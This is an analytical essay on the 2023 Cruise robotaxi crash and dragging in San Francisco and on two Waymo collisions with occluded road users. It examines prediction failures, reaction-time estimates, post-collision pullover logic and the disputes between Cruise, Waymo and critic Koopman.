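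Suppose a pedestrian has stopped in the lane next to a robotaxi, and a car is approaching her. Separate forecasts give the driver an 80 percent chance of driving on and a 20 percent chance of braking, and the pedestrian an 80 percent chance of walking clear and a 20 percent chance of staying where she is. If both take their most likely paths, they do not collide, and none of the four paths enters the robotaxi's lane. A planner that compares each path only with the robotaxi's path therefore finds no conflict.

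The car hits her if the driver drives on and she stays. The separate forecasts do not determine how likely that is, because they fit both of these situations:

| Combination | Driver has seen her | Driver has not seen her |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on, she walks clear | 80% | 64% |
| Drives on, she stays (collision) | 0% | 16% |
| Brakes, she walks clear | 0% | 16% |
| Brakes, she stays | 20% | 4% |

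In both columns, the driver drives on 80 percent of the time and the pedestrian walks clear 80 percent of the time. In the first column, the driver has seen the pedestrian and brakes whenever she stays in the road. In the second, the driver has not seen her and brakes only for unrelated reasons. If one in four collisions between them throws the pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane, the second column gives a 4 percent chance that she ends up in front of the robotaxi, compared with zero in the separate forecasts.

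Multiplying the separate forecasts for the driver and the pedestrian gives the 16 percent (0.8 × 0.2). A system without joint prediction could therefore still have found the danger in San Francisco by checking the predicted paths against each other as well as against the vehicle's own path. A computer can easily check the 190 pairs that 20 other road users form. Deciding which of the many crossing paths the vehicle should respond to is harder.

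Joint prediction might not have helped, because researchers often treat a predicted collision between road users as a mistake. Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, describe as implausible a prediction that two vehicles will cross an intersection at the same time. One of their measures of prediction quality is collision rate, where lower is better. *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024) presents a predictor designed to score well on a similar measure. Treating predicted collisions as mistakes makes sense in ordinary traffic, where people nearly always avoid each other. But a model that learns to rule out collisions may also rule out the few that are about to happen.

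A prediction method can also discard unlikely combinations of paths. One that Konstantinidis and colleagues tested multiplies the probabilities of the individual paths and keeps only the most likely combinations. Ten road users with six possible paths each have about 60 million combinations, and the method keeps six. A collision with a probability of a few percent could easily be missing from those six.

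*Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (2024) warns that failing to predict a real collision is hazardous, and measures how often predictors do this. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) found that models trained on ordinary driving often predicted a safe ending to dashcam clips that ended in a crash. Its main test used crashes involving the car with the camera, so the result is only indirect evidence about crashes between two other road users.

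Cruise's predictor was a learned model that used the motion of tracked objects and information about the scene. Exponent's published description does not make clear whether the model predicted road users' movements separately or jointly. Either kind of model could have failed to predict the collision.

### Why a human would probably have been too late

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if it had commanded full braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact. At that point, it was 21.5 feet away and traveling at 18.4 mph, and the pedestrian had only just landed in its lane.

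Braking to a stop takes 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, according to Exponent. This is longer than 0.78 seconds because a car that is slowing down takes longer to cover the same distance. If it slows steadily, its average speed is half its starting speed, so in 1.15 seconds it travels

½ × 27 × 1.15 ≈ 15.5 feet.

The remaining six feet allow for a delay of about 0.2 seconds before the brakes act.

For a human driver, Exponent divided the time before braking into detecting something, identifying it as a hazard, deciding what to do and carrying out the response. It used 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected one. The last column below shows how much of that time a driver in the robotaxi's place would have had before the last moment to brake:

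| Event the driver reacts to | Seconds before contact | Reaction time Exponent assumed | Time available to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hits her | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.0 s | 2.1 s |
| She separates from the Nissan | 1.17 | 2.0 to 3.0 s | 0.4 s |
| She lands in the lane | 0.78 | 1.1 to 1.6 s | None |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would likely have hit her in all three cases. It seems to have added the reaction and braking times, for a total of 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, and compared that with the 2.9 seconds after the Nissan's impact. This method slightly understates a driver's chance of stopping in time, because a car covers less distance while braking than at a steady speed. A driver who reacted to the impact in exactly two seconds could barely have stopped in time.

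The conclusion still holds for most drivers. Anyone who needed more than about 2.1 seconds would have been too late to avoid contact. Exponent added that glare or the pillar beside the windshield could have kept some drivers from noticing the impact. A driver who had already noticed the pedestrian standing in the Nissan's path would have had more time, but Exponent expected some drivers not to foresee the collision.

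### Why a machine had time

A machine can respond in less than two seconds to an impact that it can detect. If the robotaxi had reacted to the Nissan's impact in half a second, like the imagined automated car in *Autonomes Fahren*, it would have been about 64 feet from the point where it hit the pedestrian, judging from its recorded speeds. Full braking would have stopped it in under 21.5 feet. Even gentle braking, at 2 meters per second squared, would have stopped it in about 56 feet, including the brake delay.

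Treating a collision in the next lane as a reason to stop would have been enough, even if the robotaxi could not predict where the pedestrian would land.

The robotaxi could also have avoided her without reacting to the impact if it had been going more slowly beforehand. The next table assumes that she lands at the same time and place in each case, and that the robotaxi takes as long to respond as it really did, about 0.53 seconds from her landing to the braking command.

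| Robotaxi's driving before the impact | Speed when she lands | Distance to the point of contact |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 18.4 mph | 21.5 ft |
| Stays at 15 mph once she stops in the next lane | 15 mph | 33 ft |
| Stays at 5.5 mph until she leaves its lane, then accelerates as it really did | 17 mph | 68 ft |

In the second case, the robotaxi would have had about 22 feet left when it commanded braking. That is more than enough to stop from 15 mph, since 21.5 feet is enough to stop from 18.4 mph. In the third case, it would have had more than 50 feet left. Both estimates assume that it then braked as hard as in Exponent's calculation.

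The robotaxi therefore needed only to stop accelerating when it detected a pedestrian standing in front of an approaching car. It would then have had time to stop, despite its slow response at the end.

### The dispute over what Cruise should have expected

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi's contact with the pedestrian "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. It also found that a contributing factor was the system's failure to anticipate that she might enter the robotaxi's lane.

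Both statements could be true, because a factor can contribute to a crash without deciding whether it happens. The automated vehicle could also have begun to anticipate the collision almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. But Exponent's doubt about whether a reaction would have been enough is hard to reconcile with its own braking calculation, which leaves 2.1 seconds between that impact and the last moment to brake. The doubt would be justified for a system that responded only after the pedestrian was in its lane, which may be what Exponent had in mind.

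Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent seems to judge the robotaxi as a highly capable machine when it accelerates toward a pedestrian because it confidently predicts she will be gone, but compares it with a human driver when it fails to stop in time. The criticism is fair, because the comparison with humans suggests that many drivers would have done no better but does not establish what a machine could have done. The UN rules for automated lane-keeping set the performance of a human driver as a minimum.

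Cruise made a similar comparison in a public statement on October 24, 2023, which a state analyst reproduced in evidence to the Public Utilities Commission (Kong (2023), in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*). Cruise wrote that the robotaxi responded to the pedestrian in its path within 460 milliseconds, "faster than most human drivers", and braked aggressively. The response time is close to the half second in Exponent's timeline. But only an immediate response could have prevented contact by then, and the robotaxi began braking hard only after it had hit her.

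Cruise's main defense was that nobody could reasonably have expected the crash. According to Koopman, staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". One argued that it was unreasonable to expect that the other car would speed up and hit the pedestrian, and that she would then flip over it into the robotaxi's lane. Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The public statement added that the standard crash-avoidance tests did not include such an event and that Cruise had not encountered one in millions of miles of driving and simulation.

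This defense is convincing about the exact sequence of events. The Nissan's driver had to overlook a pedestrian standing directly ahead, and the car then swerved in both directions before the pedestrian came off it. Before the impact, nobody could have known that she would land to the right.

Koopman replies that it is "quite foreseeable" for a vehicle to hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. Even if engineers cannot practically predict a pedestrian's path after a collision, the car can slow down when a collision is about to happen nearby. Koopman gives no figures for how often pedestrians land in another lane, so the argument rests on general knowledge of what happens when a car hits someone. That knowledge is enough to justify considering the possibility, but not to determine how much weight to give it.

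Koopman also points out that if the pedestrian had seen the Nissan coming, she might have run back across the robotaxi's lane toward the curb. This is a better argument against Cruise than the collision itself, because people often turn back when their way is blocked. Slowing down near her would have been a sensible precaution whether she turned back or was hit by the Nissan.

Cruise's own simulation also weakens its defense. The company found that one of its cars in the Nissan's place would have detected and avoided the pedestrian. Its software could therefore recognize when its own car was heading for someone standing in a lane, but it did not do the same for the Nissan. The scenario's absence from standard tests is also a weak defense, since developers are expected to look for hazards beyond those on a regulator's list.

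The two sides also disagree about whether the robotaxi should have slowed down earlier, while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. It accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph in those 2.6 seconds because its software correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. Koopman argues that accelerating toward someone in a crosswalk may still have broken California law, which requires drivers to take all due care and to reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety.

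The wording can be read as allowing a driver to protect a pedestrian without slowing, so a violation is possible but not certain. Koopman makes the more persuasive practical argument that accelerating toward a pedestrian leaves less time to respond if something unexpected happens, even when the prediction that she will get out of the way is sound.

### The five questions applied to the first impact

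Before the crash, people knew that drivers sometimes hit pedestrians who are stuck between lanes and that an impact can throw a person in almost any direction. Cruise could not have foreseen this particular crash, but it could have anticipated that a person in the next lane might suddenly come back into its vehicle's lane.

The model apparently could not account for one road user hitting another and changing that person's path, as happened when the collision sent the pedestrian back into the robotaxi's lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would walk across the lane, and had done so seconds earlier. Cruise's simulation tests even included people lying on the ground.

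Evidence available in time gave the robotaxi good reason to be ready to stop, though it did not show which way the pedestrian would go. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the predicted paths were consistent with a collision between her and the Nissan. At 2.9 seconds, one of the robotaxi's cameras recorded that collision. The system's loss of tracking after the Nissan hit her was also a warning sign, because a person it had just been tracking could not have gone far.

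If the robotaxi had expected her to return, the outcome would very probably have been different. It could have stopped by braking when the Nissan hit her. If it had only stopped accelerating earlier, it could still have stopped after she landed. The main uncertainty is whether it would have recognized her quickly enough in the second case, since her classification was unstable by then, whereas in the first case it would already have been braking.

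Whether it was reasonable to act on the evidence depends on the response. At 4.8 seconds before contact, a collision was possible but far from certain. City drivers regularly approach pedestrians who then move out of the way, and a robotaxi that made an emergency stop each time would block traffic and risk a rear-end crash. A firm stop was easy to justify once the Nissan had hit the pedestrian, because such collisions are rare and a system that recognized them reliably would seldom brake for one.

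Koopman acknowledges that faster braking can produce more false alarms, or "phantom braking". That trade-off matters most in the final half second, when the robotaxi had to determine whether the unclassified object ahead was real. It matters much less for the decision to stop accelerating. That would have put the robotaxi only about 12 feet further back when the pedestrian landed, which is about half a second of driving at that speed. Even if the robotaxi took this precaution unnecessarily 50 times a day, it would lose less than half a minute.

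## San Francisco 2023: moving off with a person under the car

The Cruise robotaxi was still traveling at 18.6 mph when its front bumper hit the pedestrian. It braked to a stop, waited about a twentieth of a second, and drove on with her underneath. In the report that Cruise released, Exponent found that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

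| Seconds after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian, and the anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | A remote assistance operator in Arizona connects to the car |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault in the wheel speeds and begins to stop the car |
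| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

### How a frontal impact became a side impact

According to Cruise's recall report, its software would often make the car pull over out of traffic after a collision and would otherwise keep it where it was. The response depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it, and how severe the collision seemed.

The software classified each object it hit as either a large object, such as a motor vehicle, or a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It put every small object it could not identify in the second group. By the time of the impact, the software had largely stopped recognizing the pedestrian as a pedestrian, but this did not change its response, because it treated an unidentified small object the same way.

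The software misjudged where the pedestrian was. It assigned an impact to the front, rear, left side or right side of the car based on where it had been tracking the object just before contact. By then the pedestrian was lying so close to the bumper that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg, bent up and out toward the next lane, was still in view. With so few consistent detections, the software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

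The software responded to this side impact with an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road before parking. After a frontal impact with a vulnerable road user, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

The software had evidence that it had the impact location wrong. It had commanded braking 0.25 seconds before contact because something was in the road directly ahead, and the car travelled only about seven feet between that command and the impact. An object seven feet in front of a moving car is much more likely to hit the bumper than the door. A simple check of the impact location against the reason for braking could have exposed the error, or at least shown that the location was uncertain.

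Cruise's staff prepared another explanation before they met NHTSA the next morning. According to notes of that preparation, remote assistance had characterized the crash as a minor collision, after which the car was designed to pull over. But the car moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping, before any operator had connected, so an operator's judgment cannot have triggered the pullover.

### Twenty feet

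The robotaxi had nowhere to pull over to because it was already in the outermost lane, with a bike lane on its right behind a row of flexible posts. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the car's position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still even after misjudging the impact, since Exponent found that it already met the location requirement for this kind of stop. Koopman objects that map errors are inevitable and that a system has to be safe despite them.

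The car took seven seconds to cover the 20 feet, averaging about 2 mph but briefly reaching 7.7 mph. During that time the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the other three. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report about the crash, this happened because one wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg, which the car's systems mistook for a failed wheel-speed sensor. The car stopped in response to that supposed fault.

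It was lucky that the car stopped so soon, because a Cruise car could drive as far as 100 feet, or a whole block, to find somewhere safe to stop. Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly said the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet.

Exponent writes that the fault triggered an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to stop. Even from 7.7 mph, that means it slowed at only about 1.1 meters per second squared. Braking at 7 meters per second squared would have stopped it in half a second. Koopman points out that in Cruise's own description of a similar fault response, the car slows gradually, which is sensible when a sensor has broken but harmful if someone is under the car.

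### The minimal risk condition

Cruise described the pullover as an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. California requires driverless cars to be capable of this, and its regulations define the condition as a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle resorts to automatically when the driving system fails. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the condition as defined by SAE, the engineering society that sets the industry's terms, need not carry the lowest possible risk. It only has to be a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

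The definition concerns the risk of another crash. A car stopped in a traffic lane at night may be hit from behind, so moving it to the side usually lowers that risk. But the most urgent danger in San Francisco was to a woman the car had already hit, and any movement could injure her further.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pullover in response to criticism of robotaxis that stopped in the road. Stopped robotaxis had been blocking streets in San Francisco for months, and Koopman reports dozens of complaints from the city's emergency responders about blocked roads and disrupted emergency scenes. The public version of Exponent's report gives only the general aim of moving the car away from active traffic, so this motive is plausible but unproven.

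Human drivers face the same conflict and resolve it according to what they have hit. A driver who scrapes another car's bumper can reasonably move to the side before exchanging details, but a driver who hits a person has to stop and help, and California law makes it an offense to leave the scene. Cruise's software also distinguished people from vehicles and was able to stay stopped after a collision. Its flaws were that it allowed a pullover after some collisions with people and relied on a single estimate of the impact location to decide which ones.

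### Whether this was a behavior gap

It may seem odd to group this failure with crashes involving a pedestrian who crossed midblock or a bus that did not yield, because a person trapped under a car is not about to do anything the software could predict.

There is a good case for calling it a collision-detection error instead. According to Exponent, the root cause of the car's second movement was that the software got the impact location wrong. Cruise's recall report places the defect in the "Collision Detection Subsystem", which Cruise updated as the remedy. If the software had registered a frontal impact, the car would have stayed still, even without any change to how it predicted or represented other road users.

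If a cyclist fell against the side of a robotaxi and slid underneath, between the front and rear wheels, the software could correctly register a side impact with a vulnerable road user. Unless some other part of its logic prevented this, it would then pull over, dragging the cyclist down the street. The impact location shows where on the car the collision began, but the person may have moved since then, and the four possible locations did not include "underneath".

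The crash can be called a missing state because behavior gaps include states as well as movements, and being under the car is a state. The software had to allow for that state before moving, just as it had to allow for someone standing in front of the bumper. Koopman describes the software as having in essence forgotten that it had just run over a presumed pedestrian.

The system could have kept track of the pedestrian without a sensor under the car. Someone who was directly ahead a moment ago and has not reappeared to the left, right or behind is probably still in front of the car or beneath it. The system briefly detected her legs while she was underneath, and one of its side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the system never classified or tracked them.

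Cruise's staff seem to have recognized this problem quickly. The day after the crash, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a rapid fix meant to better detect pedestrians, including those under the vehicle. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown.

Both descriptions fit the crash, but they suggest different fixes. Correcting the impact location would have kept this car still, while representing the possibility that someone was underneath would have done that and also protected the imagined cyclist. The second description is therefore more useful to a designer. It is also less certain, because the software may have had a way to represent a person under the car that the public version of Exponent's analysis omits. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, criticizes Cruise for redacting so much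 of that analysis that even the number of cameras is blacked out.

### Staying still until someone has looked

A much simpler rule would have avoided the problem by requiring the car to stop after contact with anything other than a motor vehicle, and to stay stopped until a human had looked at the scene and cleared it to move. Koopman recommends a similar rule, a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision.

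The rule would have worked in San Francisco without better sensors, a correct track or a correct map, because the software already treated whatever the car had hit as a vulnerable road user, and the rule needs no other information. An operator connected within five seconds, while the car was still dragging the pedestrian. According to Cruise's interview notes, one operator recalled seeing her "flung onto hood of AV" and hearing the bumps, but the law firm could not confirm this with the operator. If the car had been waiting, that operator would have had a chance to keep it still.

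Like any other precaution, the rule is justified if the chance that someone is under the car or touching it is greater than C/H, where C is the harm caused by blocking the lane and H is the harm that moving would do to that person.

Suppose a stopped robotaxi delays 100 people by 20 minutes each, and their time is worth $30 an hour. C is then $1,000. A crude measure of H is the pedestrian's settlement, which was reportedly $8 million to $12 million, according to Koopman. At the lower figure, the car should stay still if the chance that someone is trapped is more than 1 in 8,000. The settlement covered more than the dragging, but even if only a tenth of it was for the dragging, the threshold is 1 in 800. After the car hits something its software presumes to be a person, the chance is far higher than that.

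The overall downside also depends on how often such contacts happen. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise in January 2025, it had analyzed 1,113 reports of conflicts between the company's cars and pedestrians, of which only five involved a collision with a pedestrian. A rule that applies after contact, but not after close calls, would therefore rarely have stopped a car because of a pedestrian.

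The rule would also stop cars that hit traffic cones, trash bags and branches, which NHTSA did not count. Suppose there were 100 harmless contacts for each of the five collisions with pedestrians, and an operator needed two minutes to clear each one. Those 500 stops would have blocked lanes for about 17 hours over the period the reports cover. That would be a nuisance, especially if a car stopped in front of a fire station, but a small one compared with the injury the rule is meant to prevent.

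A car that stays stopped after a crash is much more likely to be hit on a fast road than on a street with a 25 mph limit, and its passengers share that danger. If the connection to the operator fails, the car could be stuck until somebody reaches it. A developer could allow exceptions for situations such as a fire or a railroad crossing, but each exception relies on the software to assess the scene correctly after a crash, which Cruise's software failed to do.

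The rule also depends on the operator checking properly. The 14-second video that the car sent three minutes after the crash showed the collision but not the dragging, and Cruise's incident team at first labeled the crash minor. An operator who had only a short clip of the impact might well release a car with someone underneath. The operator would need to see live views of every side of the car, including the side camera that had the pedestrian's legs in view, and keep the car still whenever those views left any doubt. In San Francisco, the emergency responders who arrived within eight minutes asked remote assistance to keep the car still.

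Koopman goes further and argues that Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early. A person in the driver's seat would probably have prevented the dragging and could have called for help. There is no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called emergency services, but a bystander did about two minutes after the crash. However, putting a safety driver in every car would remove much of the reason for having a robotaxi, while the waiting rule has a drawback only after a collision.

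### The five questions applied to the second movement

It was well known before the crash that a car can trap someone it has run over. The robotaxi could have done so in a much more ordinary crash, such as one in which a pedestrian trips in front of it. Cruise's defense of its earlier prediction, that nobody could have expected the Nissan to throw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane, therefore does not apply to the robotaxi moving off.

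The model apparently could not represent a person under the car, at least once it had lost track of her. It could represent a frontal collision with a vulnerable road user, and classifying the crash that way would have been enough to keep the car still. The limitation came from Cruise's design, since a rule against moving until someone has checked for a trapped person does not need advanced technology.

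Before the car moved off, it had plenty of evidence that a person was under it. The software had detected an occupied space ahead and then a collision, and 1.6 seconds before the restart a front wheel had run over something hard enough to activate the anti-lock brakes. A pothole could have caused the wheel event alone, but that was unlikely so soon after a collision with a presumed pedestrian. There was more evidence once the car was moving, because something resisted its motion and legs were visible to its camera, so it could also have stopped well before it had gone 20 feet.

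Expecting someone to be under the car would have prevented the dragging, but not the two impacts or the wheel running over her. No public account distinguishes the injuries caused by the dragging from the earlier ones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote only that the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury", while Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse.

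Staying stopped in case a person was under the car would have had no downside here, because the car was already at the edge of the road and still blocked the same lane after moving 20 feet.

### The recall and the end of Cruise's service

Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems on November 2, 2023. It had estimated that the defect could again cause collisions with a risk of serious injury, at a rate of one every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives a million miles a month, that is one every ten months to about eight years.

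Cruise stated that a car with the updated software "would have remained stationary" on October 2. It had installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before resuming service. The recall report does not explain how the update works. The update may have improved the estimate of the impact location, or it may have kept the car still after a wider range of collisions. Only the second change would help a cyclist who slides under the car from the side, and Cruise's statement about one known crash is not enough to determine which change it made.

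The recall was also narrower than the investigation that prompted it. NHTSA was investigating whether Cruise's cars were appropriately cautious around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall dealt only with what a car does after a collision, and did not require the software to anticipate that a pedestrian in the next lane might be hit and thrown into the car's path.

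Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, but the company did not point it out to state or federal regulators that day and kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. The law firm that Cruise hired found no proof that Cruise's staff meant to mislead regulators, but Smith concludes that the company intentionally misled the public at some point. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and the company never restored its driverless service in San Francisco.

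When NHTSA closed its investigation, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its software was running on public roads. The agency cited this and the recall as its reasons, so it never ruled on whether the failure to anticipate the first collision was itself a safety defect.

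## People hidden from view

In San Francisco, Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian it had already detected. Other people are hidden from the start, behind a parked van or a line of stopped cars. If the software predicts paths only for road users it has detected, the car drives past the van as if nobody could step out from behind it.

No sensor on the car can detect a child crouching behind an SUV. The car can only slow down, leave more room, or move to where its sensors have a better view. Late detection is a different problem, in which the sensors have a clear view of a person but the software takes too long to recognize them. Better perception would fix that.

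Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, simulated a driver who does all of this. Engström and two of the coauthors worked at Waymo. Their simulated driver approaches a double-parked vehicle at 22 mph, compares possible plans for the next four seconds and chooses the one with the lowest score:

G = −(preference value) − (information value)

Preference value is high for plans that keep the car near the speed limit, brake gently and avoid a conflict. Information value is how much the driver expects its beliefs to change after a better look.

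When it started with a 20 percent belief that a pedestrian was behind the vehicle, the driver slowed down, then sped up once it could see that nobody was there. When the researchers let it move sideways, it moved left in its lane and got a clear view about a second earlier. When they set its belief to zero while assuming that the true chance was still 20 percent, it kept going straight at nearly full speed because it expected to learn nothing by looking.

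The researchers call this "false certainty" and compare it to a novice driver's. Software that considers only detected road users has the same fault. The pedestrian in their simulation can be in only one place and always steps out, so the simulation shows how caution could arise but not how much a real street requires.

### The speed from which a car can stop

A short calculation shows how slowly a car must pass a parked car to be able to stop for a child. If the sideways gap between the parked car and the moving car's path is g, and the child moves at speed w, the child reaches the path g/w seconds after coming into view at the edge of the parked car.

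The hardest case is a car that would arrive at that same moment, which means it is v·g/w away when the child appears. A car farther away has more room to stop, and a closer one can get past before the child reaches its path. With reaction time t and deceleration a, the car can stop if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·g/w.

Dividing by v gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = 2a·(g/w − t)

If the time the child takes to reach the car's path, g/w, is no longer than the delay before the brakes act, t, no speed is low enough to guarantee that the car stops in time.

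If the gap is 2 meters and the child jogs at 2 meters per second, the car has one second. An automated car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 meters per second squared can stop in time if it is traveling at up to 7 meters per second, or about 16 mph. For a human driver, 0.7 seconds is an optimistic reaction time. Drivers in a simulator took that long on average to recognize an obstacle and start steering, according to *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuver* (2021). With the same brakes, that driver can stop in time only at speeds up to about 9 mph.

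A car going faster than v_max hits the child at a speed of √(v·(v − v_max)):

| Approach speed | Distance when the child appears | Automated car (0.5 s) | Human driver (0.7 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 22 ft | Stops in time | Hits at 9 mph |
| 20 mph | 29 ft | Hits at 9 mph | Hits at 15 mph |
| 25 mph | 37 ft | Hits at 15 mph | Hits at 20 mph |

In this example, the automated car reacts faster than a human driver, so it does about as well approaching at 20 mph as the human does at 15 mph.

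The automated car's safe speed depends heavily on the child's assumed speed and the size of the gap. If the child runs at 3 meters per second, the safe speed falls to about 5 mph. If the child jogs as before but the car leaves 3 meters instead of 2, the safe speed rises to about 31 mph. Moving over is therefore often a better precaution than slowing down, if the lane is wide enough.

### A cyclist behind a truck

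On February 6, 2024, a Waymo car stopped at the four-way stop at 17th and Mississippi Streets in San Francisco. A delivery truck came through the intersection from the opposite direction, and then the Waymo car took its turn. A cyclist following the truck turned left across the car's path, and the car hit the cyclist.

Waymo said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the truck had hidden the cyclist and that its car braked heavily once the cyclist was fully visible. The cyclist reported minor scratches. Police described the injuries as not life-threatening, according to KTVU's *Waymo autonomous vehicle injures San Francisco cyclist*.

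Waymo's crash report, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, lists a speed of 11 mph. This is probably the speed at contact, since Waymo seems to have entered the contact speed in the same field for a later crash. Waymo has apparently not published how fast the car was going before it braked or whether its software allowed for someone behind the truck, so it is uncertain whether this was a behavior gap.

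The precaution would have caused little delay, because a moving truck hides the space behind it only briefly. An 8-meter truck traveling at 10 mph passes a given point in about two seconds. The Waymo car could have waited that long before entering the intersection, or crept forward until it had a clear view.

### A child near a school

The second crash happened at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), is the most detailed public account. A Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north, past five vehicles waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane.

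A 9-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the line, on the side facing away from the Waymo car. She went around the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but still hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

The car was traveling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit before it braked. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, the car did not detect her late, and the remaining question is whether it should have been going slower than 17 mph.

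A slightly lower speed would probably have been enough. The distance needed to brake from one speed to another depends on the difference between their squares. The braking that slowed this car from 17 to 6 mph would therefore have brought it to a complete stop from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

This assumes that the car was in the same place when the girl appeared. It leaves out the shorter distance a slower car covers before braking, which would also have helped. The girl had also crossed almost the full width of the car from left to right, so the car might have missed her if it had arrived a few tenths of a second later.

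A 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. The published figures do not show that the car broke that limit, since it could have accelerated normally from 15 to 17 mph within 20 feet.

NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency planned to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", including whether it kept to posted speed limits, and how it behaved after the impact. The Waymo did better after the impact than Cruise's car had. NTSB found that the Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately and moved to the curb only after a remote worker had called 911 and given it directions.

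The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records.

### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo argued that its car did better than a person would have. It estimated that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph.

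Waymo did not name the model behind this estimate, but it appears to be NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), which represents a driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the road. Waymo tested it on reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. NIEON avoided 62 percent of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75 percent, according to The Robot Report.

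The model measures the driver's response time from the first surprising evidence, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo sets that time. Researchers measured how long the surprising event took to unfold in real conflicts, which they call the ramp-up time, and how long drivers with their eyes on the road took to respond. They then fitted a straight line:

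response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

When a child runs out, the ramp-up time is short, so the simulated driver responds quickly. Waymo can make the driver respond faster or slower by changing the intercept.

The 14 mph estimate is plausible. If both the car and the modeled driver brake at 7 meters per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 12 feet and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 4. A car at 17 mph covers the 8-foot difference in about 0.3 seconds, so Waymo's claim requires only that its car started braking that much earlier than an attentive person would have.

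### Whether a careful driver would have slowed already

In the estimate, the human driver is in the same place at the same 17 mph. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that this leaves out the caution a driver should show before a child becomes visible. A careful and competent driver would have noticed the drop-off traffic and slowed down. Koopman considers a child appearing between stopped cars there to be routine, calling it "a Friday at school dropoff".

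Based on the crash figures, a driver who braked as hard as the Waymo car, but 0.3 seconds later, could have stopped in time from about 13 mph. A driver who slowed by 4 mph on seeing the line of cars would therefore have avoided the girl, even with that delay.

In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman makes the related point that young drivers have faster reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records. Koopman also argues that Waymo's good overall injury record will not satisfy the public unless its cars compare well with human drivers in individual crashes.

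This criticism shows that Waymo's comparison is incomplete, but not that the car drove carelessly. The car was traveling 8 mph below the posted limit, but Waymo has not said whether this was because the software had allowed for hidden children or because the car was still speeding up after its turn. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged.

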